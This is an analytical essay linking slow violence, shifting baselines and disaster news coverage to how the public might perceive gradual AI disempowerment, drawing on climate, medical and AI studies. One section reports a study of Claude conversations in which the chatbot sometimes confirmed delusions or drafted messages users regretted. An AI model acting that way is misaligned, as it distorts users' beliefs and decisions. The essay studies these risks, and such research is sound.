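# Slow violence and slow-onset climate harm as precedents for communicating gradual AI disempowerment

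## Slow violence, slow-onset harm and gradual AI disempowerment

Slow violence is harm that builds up gradually, takes effect late and spreads over so much time and space that people seldom think of it as violence. The literary scholar Rob Nixon set out the idea in a 2011 book, with pollution, deforestation and climate change in mind. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any machine seizing power, as artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over the work for which those institutions now need people. Warning the public about either one means keeping attention on a harm that doesn't happen on a particular date. Climate communicators have worked on that problem for decades and have tested many of their methods, but whether those methods would work for AI is an open question.

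### Violence without an event

Nixon (2011), in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, defines slow violence as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight". He says its destruction is delayed and dispersed across time and space, and that it wears its victims down in a way that "is typically not viewed as violence at all". His examples include thawing ice, acidifying oceans, the radioactive aftermath of wars, and toxic drift (the spread of poisons from where they were released).

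Nixon's definition of slow violence mixes two kinds of property. "Gradual", "delayed" and "dispersed" describe the harm, while "out of sight" and "not viewed as violence" describe how observers perceive it. Critics have asked whose sight Nixon means, since people who live beside a poisoned river can usually see the harm. Communicators cannot change how the harm unfolds, but a story, a chart or a court case might change how people perceive it.

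Nixon contrasts slow violence with the usual picture of violence as an event that is immediate, explosive and visible to everyone at once. He opens with a confidential World Bank memo of December 1991, in which Lawrence Summers called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country impeccable. (Summers has since said that he did not mean it as a serious proposal.) Nixon observes that if Summers had advocated invading Africa with weapons of mass destruction, everyone would have recognised the plan as violent, but a plan to send poisons there, which would do its damage over many years, is seen as economics.

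In 1969, the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung broadened the meaning of "violence" beyond personal violence, in which one person hurts another, to include "structural violence", the harm that social arrangements cause without an individual attacker. Poor people who fall ill more often because health care is for sale suffer structural violence in this sense. Nixon takes from Galtung the interest in hidden agency and in harm that is hard to perceive, but he objects that Galtung's account leaves out change over time. Galtung himself called structural violence "essentially static" and compared it to tranquil waters. Nixon emphasizes time because it can weaken the connection between an act and the injury, until the violence is "decoupled from its original causes". Researchers can study the harm from an unequal health system as it happens, whereas a buried poison may start killing people after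 the company that buried it has closed.

The invisibility of slow violence is partly an accident of human attention, but some people also profit from the delay between an act and its harm. In a 2011 interview with the journal Social Text, Nixon argued that those who dump toxic electronic waste or fire depleted-uranium weapons can count on the public to forget the original act before the casualties appear, and so can "build forgetfulness into their economic strategy".

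Nixon describes the representational challenge as "how to devise arresting stories, images, and symbols" for harm whose effects come late. Burning towers and tsunamis easily hold an audience's attention, but the slow accumulation of greenhouse gas has no central character, and some of its victims have not yet been born. Nixon notes that campaigners have tried to get around this by turning "glacial", once a dead metaphor for slowness, into an image of alarmingly fast loss.

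Nixon is persuasive that the problem exists, but he has less to offer on whether stories solve it. He is a literary scholar, so his evidence consists of close readings of writers such as Rachel Carson, Ken Saro-Wiwa and Arundhati Roy. The book contains no measurements of what an audience noticed, believed or did afterwards, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### Two disasters in Bhopal

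In 1984, toxic gas leaked from the Union Carbide factory in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Pollution from the disaster will keep affecting residents for decades. *Rob Nixon*, Per Esben Myren-Svelstad's 2019 summary of Nixon's book for the Western Norway University of Applied Sciences (HVL), presents the case as one of Nixon's most telling examples.

The leak fits the ordinary picture of a disaster because it had a date, a place, a company's name and bodies in the street. The contamination has a known place but few of the other features. It is hard to count how many people it has killed. If a resident falls ill twenty years after the leak, it is also hard to prove what made her ill and who is responsible. Answers come late, and the parties dispute them. Nixon writes that the effects "may range from the cellular to the transnational", which helps explain why no camera crew can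 film them.

Bhopal is a useful example because the gas leak and the later contamination involved the same city, the same company and many of the same victims. If the world paid more attention to the leak, differences in distance or poverty cannot explain why, which leaves speed and the difficulty of proof. The comparison is imperfect because the leak made Bhopal famous, and that fame has brought attention to the contamination ever since. A town with the same poisons in its water but no gas leak would presumably have had a harder time getting attention.

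### Slow-onset events

Climate diplomats have a drier term for harm of this kind. In the Cancun Agreements of 2010, the parties to the United Nations climate convention recognised a need to understand and reduce the "loss and damage" that climate change causes, and they named two sources of it: extreme weather events and slow onset events. A footnote lists eight examples of the latter:

- sea level rise
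- increasing temperatures
- ocean acidification
- glacial retreat and related impacts
- salinization
- land and forest degradation
- loss of biodiversity
- desertification

"Event" is an odd word for most slow-onset harms, since nobody can name the day on which a region turned to desert. The diplomats' category sorts harms only by speed. With "slow violence", Nixon also accuses somebody of causing the harm and the rest of us of not looking. A slow-onset harm needs no perpetrator, and plenty of people can be watching it closely, as scientists have watched the sea with tide gauges.

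Describing a loss of human influence to AI as "slow-onset" is a claim about its pace, while describing it as "slow violence" also implies that it injures people, that someone is responsible and that the public has failed to see it. Each of these claims needs its own argument.

The second difference, which will matter more, is that scientists can measure most of the eight items on the list in degrees, centimetres or units of acidity, but they have no such unit for influence.

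### How gradual disempowerment would work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other is that economies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence on people may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

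Suppose that firms in a country start to hand office work to AI systems. A firm that keeps its staff pays wages and social security contributions and waits years for a trainee to become an expert, while its rival copies a trained system for the price of computing. The first firm either switches to AI too or loses business. As more firms switch, wages shrink as a share of national income (in the United States that share has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century), and the profits of AI-run businesses grow. Expecting this, young people and employers invest less in human skills, which makes replacing the next workers even more attractive.

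The change then affects government revenue. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has selfish reasons to educate them, keep the peace with them and listen to their complaints. Those reasons weaken once most of its revenue comes from taxes on AI profits. Citizens can still strike or refuse to pay tax, but a strike disrupts little and they were already paying only a small share of the tax. If AI systems also do the work of the police and the army, no officer is left who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Elections may well continue, but the government faces far fewer consequences for disregarding voters.

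Kulveit and colleagues stress that the effect can come entirely from people and organisations following their local incentives, so no AI system in this chain has to plot or even malfunction.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would move the problem instead of solving it. Citizens would depend on the state for their livelihood while the state depended on them for very little, so it would gain leverage over them just when they had lost theirs over it. The paper also argues that people who noticed what was happening could not rely on one institution to rein in another. Firms that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which puts pressure on the institutions that might have resisted.

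The argument's best evidence is for its middle step, that governments can be less responsive when they need less from their citizens. Political scientists have observed this in "rentier states", countries whose governments live on oil or similar income. But Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that courts, constitutions and political habit also hold governments to account. A reader who thinks these matter more than a government's need for its citizens can accept all the argument's claims about the offices and still reject its conclusion about parliament.

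Gradual disempowerment is hard to communicate because it could go far while every familiar indicator looked healthy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of influence falls, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy and food. In a simplified model they present, wages first rise and then collapse before automation is complete. Public services might improve, and crime and petty corruption might fall. People living through the relative phase would therefore have few harms to report to a journalist.

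### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a second, philosophical account of gradual harm from AI. It distinguishes two ways AI could lead to existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. On what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by an AI system far more intelligent than any human. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society's capacity to recover "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh herself compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each look minor but together change the climate.

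She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into networked household devices and use them to attack power grids. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as autocracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but all of them together weaken it so much that a modest shock is enough to make it collapse.

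The two accounts end very differently, although Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, treats them as one while objecting that both leave out the resistance that such changes would provoke. Kasirzadeh's path ends in a collapse that happens at a particular time, so her message to the public could resemble a flood warning that urges people to strengthen the defences before the storm. A flood warning is a poor model for the account by Kulveit and colleagues, which doesn't require a collapse. The economy might keep growing and the trains might keep running, with people no longer able to decide where anything is headed.

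Both accounts are hypotheses about the future. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental AI progress could lead to a permanent loss of influence, not that it has done so. Evidence that firms are replacing some workers is relevant to the first step in that process, but provides little information about whether a permanent loss of influence will follow. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that somebody would have to start tracking, such as AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation.

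This puts the communicator in a different position from the writers Nixon discusses. Carson could point to dead birds and the Bhopal campaigners to patients, so their task was to make people see a harm that already existed. A writer on gradual disempowerment must first persuade people that the harm is coming before choosing images and stories to convey it.

### Slow violence in writing about AI

Two authors have already carried Nixon's term over to AI, and neither of them uses it for disempowerment.

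Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, applies the idea of slow violence to law. Teo worries that AI gradually wears down the framework that makes human rights worth having, whereas most writers on AI and human rights ask whether a given system infringes a given right, such as privacy or freedom of expression. She traces this erosion at three levels. First, the framework should equip individuals to challenge powerful bodies, but they are less and less able to understand how an AI system harmed them or to hold anyone to account for it. Second, the reasons lawyers had for formulating particular rights, including freedom of thought, break down under new conditions. Third, human dignity, the idea on which the rest of the framework is based, cannot meet some of the new challenges even when interpreted generously.

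Utz (2026), in *Environmental Slow AI*, stays much closer to Nixon's own subject. She writes about the electricity, water, hardware and waste behind each request to a generative AI system. The user sees a chat window, but the data centre, its cooling plant and the chip factory are somewhere else, and some of the damage falls on later generations. Utz cites a finding that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 6 per cent of the city water of West Des Moines, Iowa, in a single month. She reads Nixon as a theorist of perception more than of speed, so she proposes showing users an estimate of the energy or water each request uses as they make it, much as food packaging carries nutrition labels.

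The three harms are easy to confuse because all are slow and involve AI, but an example shows how they differ. Suppose an AI system rejects a woman's application for a disability benefit. For Utz, the harm is the water and power used to make the decision, which would be the same if the system had approved her application. For Teo, the harm is that she cannot find out why she was rejected and has nobody to hold responsible. For Kulveit and colleagues, the underlying harm would be that the state no longer needed anything from people like her, and so had little reason to care whether they were satisfied, even if she received a full explanation and had a formal right of appeal.

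The harm Teo describes overlaps with theirs, since people who cannot get an explanation are also badly placed to press for change. The harm Utz describes hardly overlaps with either. It is also the easiest to communicate, because engineers can estimate the energy that one request uses and show the figure on a screen, while nobody knows how to show a loss of political leverage that way.

### What makes a slow harm legible

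A harm is legible when people able to act on it can notice it, recognise it as harm and trace it to a cause. These three conditions are separate, and for each one Nixon describes cases in which it fails while the others might have held.

Harm goes unnoticed when it happens where nobody looks. Radiation and many chemicals cause damage inside cells, and Nixon points out that in poor people the resulting illnesses often go undiagnosed and untreated. This happens because no doctor has examined the patient, not because anyone has decided that the illness is acceptable.

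People can fail to recognise a harm even when they know its source well. In 1961 Frantz Fanon, the theorist of anticolonial revolt, used a spray gun full of the insecticide DDT as an approving metaphor for the struggle against the colonisers' church. DDT was familiar enough to serve as an image of healthy cleansing. A year later Carson's *Silent Spring* made a broad international public aware of the casualties that DDT caused. Her readers already knew that DDT existed, so her task was to change how they understood it.

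Tracing a known harm to its cause can take decades. During the Vietnam War, American forces sprayed Agent Orange, a herbicide containing dioxins, which are poisons that build up in fatty tissue and pass along the food chain. In a 2002 study that Nixon cites, the environmental scientist Arnold Schecter found dioxin in the blood of people in Bien Hoa at 135 times the level in Hanoi, far to the north of the spraying. By then, an American medical committee had begun to link the chemical to particular diseases. The list had reached seventeen conditions when Nixon wrote, and new evidence on Parkinson's disease appeared as late as 2009. The work took more than thirty years, even though investigators knew which chemical was used and which army had sprayed it, and had an unsprayed city for comparison.

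Gradual disempowerment would probably pass the first test most easily, because people notice and talk about it when software replaces the staff of a call centre or a tax office. Recognising the harm looks harder. The new service may be cheaper and quicker, and people lose leverage that most of them never knew they had and use only in a crisis. Tracing the harm looks harder still, since thousands of firms and ministries would each have made a defensible decision, and there would be no single company to sue, as there was with Union Carbide. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack outside reference points for judging how well many of these institutions serve people. If AI spreads through every economy at about the same time, there will also be no untouched country to serve as a comparison, as Hanoi did.

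## Why people stop noticing gradual change

Even without an unaffected country to compare against, people can compare the present with the past, but they mostly use the recent past. As recent conditions replace older ones in memory, their standard of what is normal moves too. This is called the shifting baseline, and the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the problem in 1995. In McGill University's account of his essay, fishers retire with fewer fish in the water than when they started, and the next generation takes the lower number as normal because it never saw the lake as it was fifty years earlier.

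Pauly's baseline shifts because newcomers replace the people who remember earlier conditions. Research on how Americans talk about the weather suggests that a single person's baseline also shifts within a few years.

### Two billion tweets

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied which period of the past people compare the weather with when they judge whether it is normal. They collected 2.18 billion geolocated tweets posted by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They identified tweets about weather with a list of words, checked 6,000 of the classifications by hand, and counted the weather tweets for each county and week. People comment more on weather that is unusual for the place and season, so the researchers used the count to gauge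 how remarkable people found a temperature.

The researchers used each county's average temperature for each week of the year from 1981 to 1990 as a fixed baseline. The test was possible because temperatures have since changed unevenly across counties and seasons. For example, two counties might each have a winter week 3 °C colder than the same week in the 1980s, one for the sixth year running and the other for the first time. People in both counties would comment on the cold equally if they judged it against the 1980s, but those used to it would comment less if they judged it against recent years.

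In the coldest quarter of the data, an unusually cold week prompted extra tweets about the weather when such cold was new, but not in counties that had already had more than five such years in a row. The statistical model allowed for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users, and estimated how temperatures in each of the previous 15 years affected comment on the present week. Cold weeks between two and eight years earlier reduced the number of tweets about the present cold, and those from two to four years earlier had the largest effect. Moore and colleagues therefore concluded that people base their sense of normal weather on roughly two to eight years earlier. People got used to hot, humid weeks even faster, although there were fewer of these weeks and the estimates are less precise.

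Tweets are an imperfect measure of what people notice. *Using remarkability to define coastal flooding thresholds* supports the method, finding that tweets about flooding respond as expected to the height of the tide. But Twitter users are only part of the population, and the hot-weather result became smaller and very uncertain when Moore and colleagues included dry places. A bigger problem is that someone may know the winters have changed but find it too dull to mention again. Moore and colleagues did find that belief in climate change varies across counties with how temperatures compare to the recent baseline, even after allowing for warming since the 1980s, but they present this only as a preliminary result.

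### Silence without relief

People seem to stop talking about extreme temperatures without having adapted to them. Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that contained no weather words, using two standard programs that score language as positive or negative. Extreme cold and humid heat both made people's tweets more negative, and this effect remained after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after the number of weather tweets had returned to its usual level. If people had adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners or warmer coats, the effect should have faded along with the comments about the weather.

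So people seem to have normalised the temperatures: they stopped finding them remarkable but still felt worse because of them. The evidence is reasonably good but narrow. The researchers found no sign of adaptation over 15 years, but this doesn't rule out slower adaptation, and heat affects more than mood. Air conditioning, for example, can prevent deaths without making people's tweets more cheerful. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* cites research on suicide rates and emergency department visits that also points to a lack of adaptation.

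Moore and colleagues call their result a "boiling frog" effect, after the proverb in which a frog jumps out of hot water but stays in slowly heated water until it cooks. Real frogs leave slowly heated water. The World Economic Forum (2019) calls the metaphor "scientifically inaccurate", and Moore and colleagues call it apocryphal. The proverb can illustrate the effect but isn't evidence for it. It is also not a very close illustration, because the frog in the proverb doesn't feel the heat, whereas the Twitter users apparently felt it and stopped mentioning it.

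### The arithmetic of a moving baseline

Suppose that a quantity rises steadily at a rate *r* each year, and that people compare its present level with the level *L* years ago. The difference they feel is

felt change = *r* × *L*

In this formula, the warming people feel does not depend on how long the temperature has been rising. If the temperature rises by 0.03 °C a year and people's remembered baseline is the temperature five years earlier, they feel a warming of 0.15 °C. They still feel 0.15 °C after 50 years, when the total warming is 1.5 °C, and after a century, when it is 3 °C.

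Five years is the middle of the two-to-eight-year period. Because the more recent years in that period count for more, the true lag is probably a little shorter, and a lag of four years would reduce the felt warming to 0.12 °C. Either amount of warming is tiny compared with normal variation in the weather. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 climate simulations of the United States under a high-emissions scenario. By the end of the century, the warming was very large relative to 1981 to 2010 but barely above zero relative to the moving baseline, and on average 26 per cent of years were cooler than people would have expected.

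The formula also implies that people stop noticing a harm soon after it stops getting worse. If the warming stopped after 50 years, the felt change would drop to zero within a few more years, although all 1.5 °C would still be there. A survey taken then might find that hardly anyone saw a problem, and a politician could take this as proof that people had never lost anything.

This assumes that people rely on memory alone and that the change is smooth. Moore and colleagues expect that storms, droughts, wildfires and floods may be harder to normalise than average temperatures.

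### Later tests

The best independent support comes from news coverage. Pianta and Sisco (2020), in *A hot topic in hot times*, collected 1.7 million online articles that mentioned climate change or global warming, published between April 2014 and October 2019 in the 28 countries then in the European Union. They compared each week's temperature with the average for the same week over the previous one, two, three and up to 20 years, to see which comparison best predicted the amount of coverage. The average over the previous five years predicted it best. The effect of temperature on coverage was half as large with baselines of 15 to 20 years, and about half as large with 1951 to 1980, a baseline common among climate scientists.

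Pianta and Sisco's European result is better read as support for a recent baseline than as a second measurement of five years. It is nearly the same number of years as in the Twitter study, but Pianta and Sisco counted articles about climate change, whereas Moore and colleagues counted remarks about the weather. The European models with short and long baselines also fit the data almost equally well. The Twitter study seems to have had no failed replication, but also no direct repeat on new data.

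If people remember only the last few years of weather, official records might help them notice longer-term change. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* (Hyde and Albarracín, 2023) matched a survey of 1,605 American adults to weather-station data going back to 1949. It defined a "record heat day" as one hotter than any earlier reading for that place and calendar date. People can't tell from the heat alone whether a day has set a record, since that depends on earlier temperatures on the same date. Yet people in counties with more record days were more likely to say that excessive heat across the country had got worse in 2022. How far the year's temperatures departed from the long-run average had no significant effect of its own.

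Each record day moved answers by only 0.008 points on a five-point scale, so it would take about 16 of them to match the gap between a Democrat and a political independent. Record days also made no significant difference to whether people believed in climate change. Still, the effect suggests that a comparison with the distant past can influence people if somebody makes it for them. Charts can also help. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact* (2025) found that charts that reduce each year to a yes or no create an illusion of sudden shifts.

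### The formula applied to AI

Nobody has measured how far back people look when judging what is normal in their dealings with AI, so applying the formula to AI is inference.

Suppose that AI systems take over a further 2 per cent of a ministry's decisions every year, and that people's sense of what is normal lags five years behind. After 30 years the systems would make 60 per cent of the decisions, but the people who deal with the ministry would feel a shift of only 10 percentage points. If the systems took over 10 per cent a year instead, people would feel a shift of 50 points after five years. Faster change is easier to notice, so in this respect it could be easier to warn people about AI than about the climate. The trend in AI is also easier to see because ministries seldom give automated tasks back to clerks, whereas the weather varies in both directions.

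There are reasons to doubt this advantage. People may get used to software much faster than to weather. If the lag for AI were one year instead of five, a takeover at 10 per cent a year would feel no bigger than one at 2 per cent a year does with a five-year lag. People may also lose influence far more slowly than AI systems improve, and the loss of influence is what they need to notice. A woman can be amazed by every new chatbot and not notice that her union's strikes have stopped mattering. Pauly's mechanism would also apply to the ministry, since the clerks who remember how it worked before will retire and their replacements will have nothing to compare it with.

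### Erosion that memory would miss

Some evidence already exists on how AI changes people's abilities, mostly from medicine and short experiments. It concerns loss of skill rather than loss of influence, but it shows how easily a person could miss a decline.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study from The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI software to point out possible growths during examinations. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) before the introduction and 22.4 per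 cent (145 of 648) after it.

That is a fall of about a fifth, but an individual doctor would have had trouble seeing it. In the later period each doctor did an average of 34 examinations without the software, so the fall meant finding adenomas in about eight patients instead of about ten. Patients differ, and a doctor who misses an adenoma does not know it. The decline became visible because the centres belonged to an existing trial network and somebody could compare the two periods. (The detection rates don't reveal whether any of the doctors had noticed a change.)

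Doctors and patients in the study were not randomly assigned, and each period lasted only three months, so a change in season or in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The confidence interval is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A newer Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after losing it, a difference that could easily be chance. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, which was not a significant change either.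 Some of these seven did very few examinations in the last phase, and the doctors estimated polyp sizes by eye, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Skill may dip while doctors use the software and recover after they stop. The Polish situation is closer to gradual disempowerment, because that hypothesis assumes that institutions keep their AI systems.

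Randomised experiments give firmer evidence that AI help can cause at least a brief decline. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American volunteers a series of fraction problems. Half of them had an AI assistant that could supply the answers, until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. The AI group solved 57 per cent of those three, and the control group 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI help may have let weaker participants avoid exclusion. When the researchers screened everyone with a test beforehand, the AI group solved 71 per cent and the control group 77 per cent, a smaller but still statistically significant gap. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so they provide little evidence about the effects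 of years of use.

None of these results shows that people are unaware of their own decline. The most direct evidence comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), in which participants discussed news items with an AI system that helped them spot false ones. About 27 per cent of participants reported that they had become better at detecting misinformation, although their measured performance had declined. AI users in a dial test, in which an audience rates a message moment by moment, also did not think AI was making them dumber. Self-reports are therefore a poor way to find out whether AI has weakened people.

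### Conversations that users liked

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, comes closer to the subject of influence. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. By this definition, losing a skill is not disempowering in itself, so someone who owns a GPS receiver is not disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

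The researchers usually could not see what users did after a conversation, so they mainly measured the conversation's *potential* to disempower them. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of handing moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

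To see whether users minded the three distortions, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Where the transcript suggested that harm had actually happened, users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it, gave ratings far below average.

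We would expect this split if people object only to harm they recognise, but part of it comes from the method. The researchers often identified actions against a user's values by the user's expressions of regret, so low ratings in that group are to be expected. High ratings in other groups do not necessarily mean that users failed to notice harm. A rating covers a whole conversation, which may have been helpful in other ways, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may like to defer. The data come from one company's product, and the AI raters sometimes misclassified conversations. The study also looks at individuals in single conversations, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whether institutions still need people.

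Disempowerment potential also appeared to become more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. New models came out at about that time, but different people may also have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. A sample of ordinary conversations from the whole period could have helped separate these explanations, but Anthropic keeps those for only a limited time.

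## Why news and institutions respond to events rather than processes

Editors mostly want something that has happened since yesterday, and relief agencies and regulators often have procedures that start only after an event. People who have stopped noticing a slow change may therefore not be able to rely on the news or institutions to catch it for them. The best evidence on how news coverage affects official help comes from natural disasters.

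### Two storms in India

In May 1999 a storm in India killed a reported 278 people. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television covered the shooting at length and did not mention the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered a storm that killed 250 people in India. Two days after that coverage, the US ambassador declared the storm a disaster, which released American relief money. He made no such declaration for the 1999 storm.

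*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examines whether these storms were typical. It checks 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002 against an archive of American evening news broadcasts. It counts a disaster as covered if a story mentioned both the country and the type of disaster and aired between two days before the disaster and 40 days after it. The networks covered about one disaster in ten, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about one in five.

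To test whether news coverage affects disaster relief, Eisensee and Strömberg used competing news, which changes how much coverage a disaster gets without changing how bad it is. An earthquake in Peru does no less damage during the Olympics, but it has to compete with them for space in a half-hour bulletin. Comparing relief for covered and uncovered disasters would show little about whether coverage affects aid, because a terrible earthquake would attract both cameras and aid even if coverage had no influence on officials. Officials may also brief reporters about disasters they already plan to help with.

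They measured this competition by how far the days after a disaster overlapped with an Olympic Games, and by "news pressure", the number of minutes that the top three stories took up each day, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, the top three stories took up sixteen and a half minutes. Neither measure was related to how many people the disasters killed or affected, as the method requires.

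Disasters during the Olympics were on average 5 percentage points less likely to reach the news and 6 points less likely to receive American relief. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. When the top three news stories ran 2.4 minutes longer, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 points and its chance of relief by 3.

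Combining the two measures, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that news coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points, with a standard error of 25. This estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which reach the news on a quiet day but not on a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake was certain to bring relief with or without television coverage, and many small disasters had no chance of receiving any. Averaged over all disasters, the effect of coverage is unlikely to exceed 16 percentage points.

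Big news might also distract officials directly, rather than by displacing disasters from television. That is less plausible for the Olympics than for a war or a scandal, and the effect on relief remained when the researchers dropped the four summer Games that had turned political. The method can't separate television's effect from that of newspapers, though, since the same stories presumably crowd out disasters in both.

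People trying to publicise a slow process can use this finding because, unlike the timing of an earthquake, they can choose the day they release a report on soil loss or automation. In the American archive, May and June were the quietest months for news, while September and November were busy.

### The 38,920 figure

The study's most quoted result is that for every person a volcano kills, 38,920 people must die in a food shortage for the networks to be equally likely to cover the two disasters.

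The number comes from a regression that predicts the probability of coverage from the type of disaster, the number of people killed and affected (both as logarithms), and the country, year and month. With all of these equal except the type, a volcano was 64 percentage points more likely to make the news than a food shortage. Deaths raise the probability slowly. The coefficient on the logarithm of deaths is 0.0605, so ten times as many deaths add about 14 points. Making up 64 points therefore takes an enormous increase:

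ratio of deaths = exp(0.64 ÷ 0.0605) ≈ 39,300

Rounding in the published coefficients would explain the small difference from 38,920. The table gives the figures for ten types of disaster, starting with the most newsworthy.

| Type of disaster | Share on US television news | Deaths needed to match one volcano death | Share receiving US relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
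| Fire | 14% | 12 | 13% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 | 6% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 | 1% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

(The paper's introduction gives the figure as 40,000 deaths in a drought, but its own table puts droughts at 2,395.)

Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017) attributes the neglect of food shortages to their gradual onset. The ranking fits that explanation only loosely. Landslides, which bury people within minutes, rank below floods and storms, and cold waves, which arrive within days, rank below droughts. The estimated gap between floods and droughts is also barely larger than the standard error on the drought estimate.

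The ratio of 38,920 is very imprecise. The data contain only 38 food shortages, so if 3 per cent made the news, only about one did. Changing the food-shortage estimate by one standard error would multiply or divide the ratio by about five. The ratio also extrapolates beyond the data. To match a volcano that killed ten people, a food shortage would have to kill about 389,000, but the deadliest disaster in the data killed 300,000.

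The researchers counted stories in a way that further disadvantages slow disasters. They stopped counting 40 days after the recorded date, so a report from the fifth month of a famine would have been left out. They also excluded "complex emergencies", a category that includes wars, and so probably missed some of the famines that television covered most. The figure is fair shorthand for how little attention the networks paid to hunger, but it shouldn't be used to measure how much coverage a disaster loses by being slow.

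Even a famine is an event compared with endemic hunger. Eisensee and Strömberg cite the economist Amartya Sen's 1984 argument that the media draw relief towards famines and away from endemic hunger because famines are more dramatic. Endemic hunger is missing from the table because nobody enters it in a disaster database. In this respect, gradual disempowerment is more like endemic hunger than any of the ten types of disaster.

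The last column of the table is evidence against the idea that institutions simply follow news coverage. The relief office helped in 30 per cent of droughts but only 21 per cent of earthquakes, although the networks covered hardly any droughts. It also helped in 68 per cent of locust plagues and other infestations. Droughts affected more people on average than earthquakes (5.7 million against 173,000), so the need for help may have been greater, and coverage might have brought even more of it. But American officials evidently could respond to a slow disaster that was not on television, if they had a procedure for declaring one.

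### Floods are fast too

More recent data allow another check on whether speed is what matters for coverage. *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) uses about 135 million articles from 466 news outlets in 123 countries, published from 2016 to 2023. For each disaster, it compares the number of articles foreign outlets published about the affected country in the first three days with the number in the surrounding days. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. The preprint and the University of Warwick's *Research finds that global media distorts coverage of climate disasters* (2026) put the number of disasters at 3,769, while the University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026) puts it at over 2,600.

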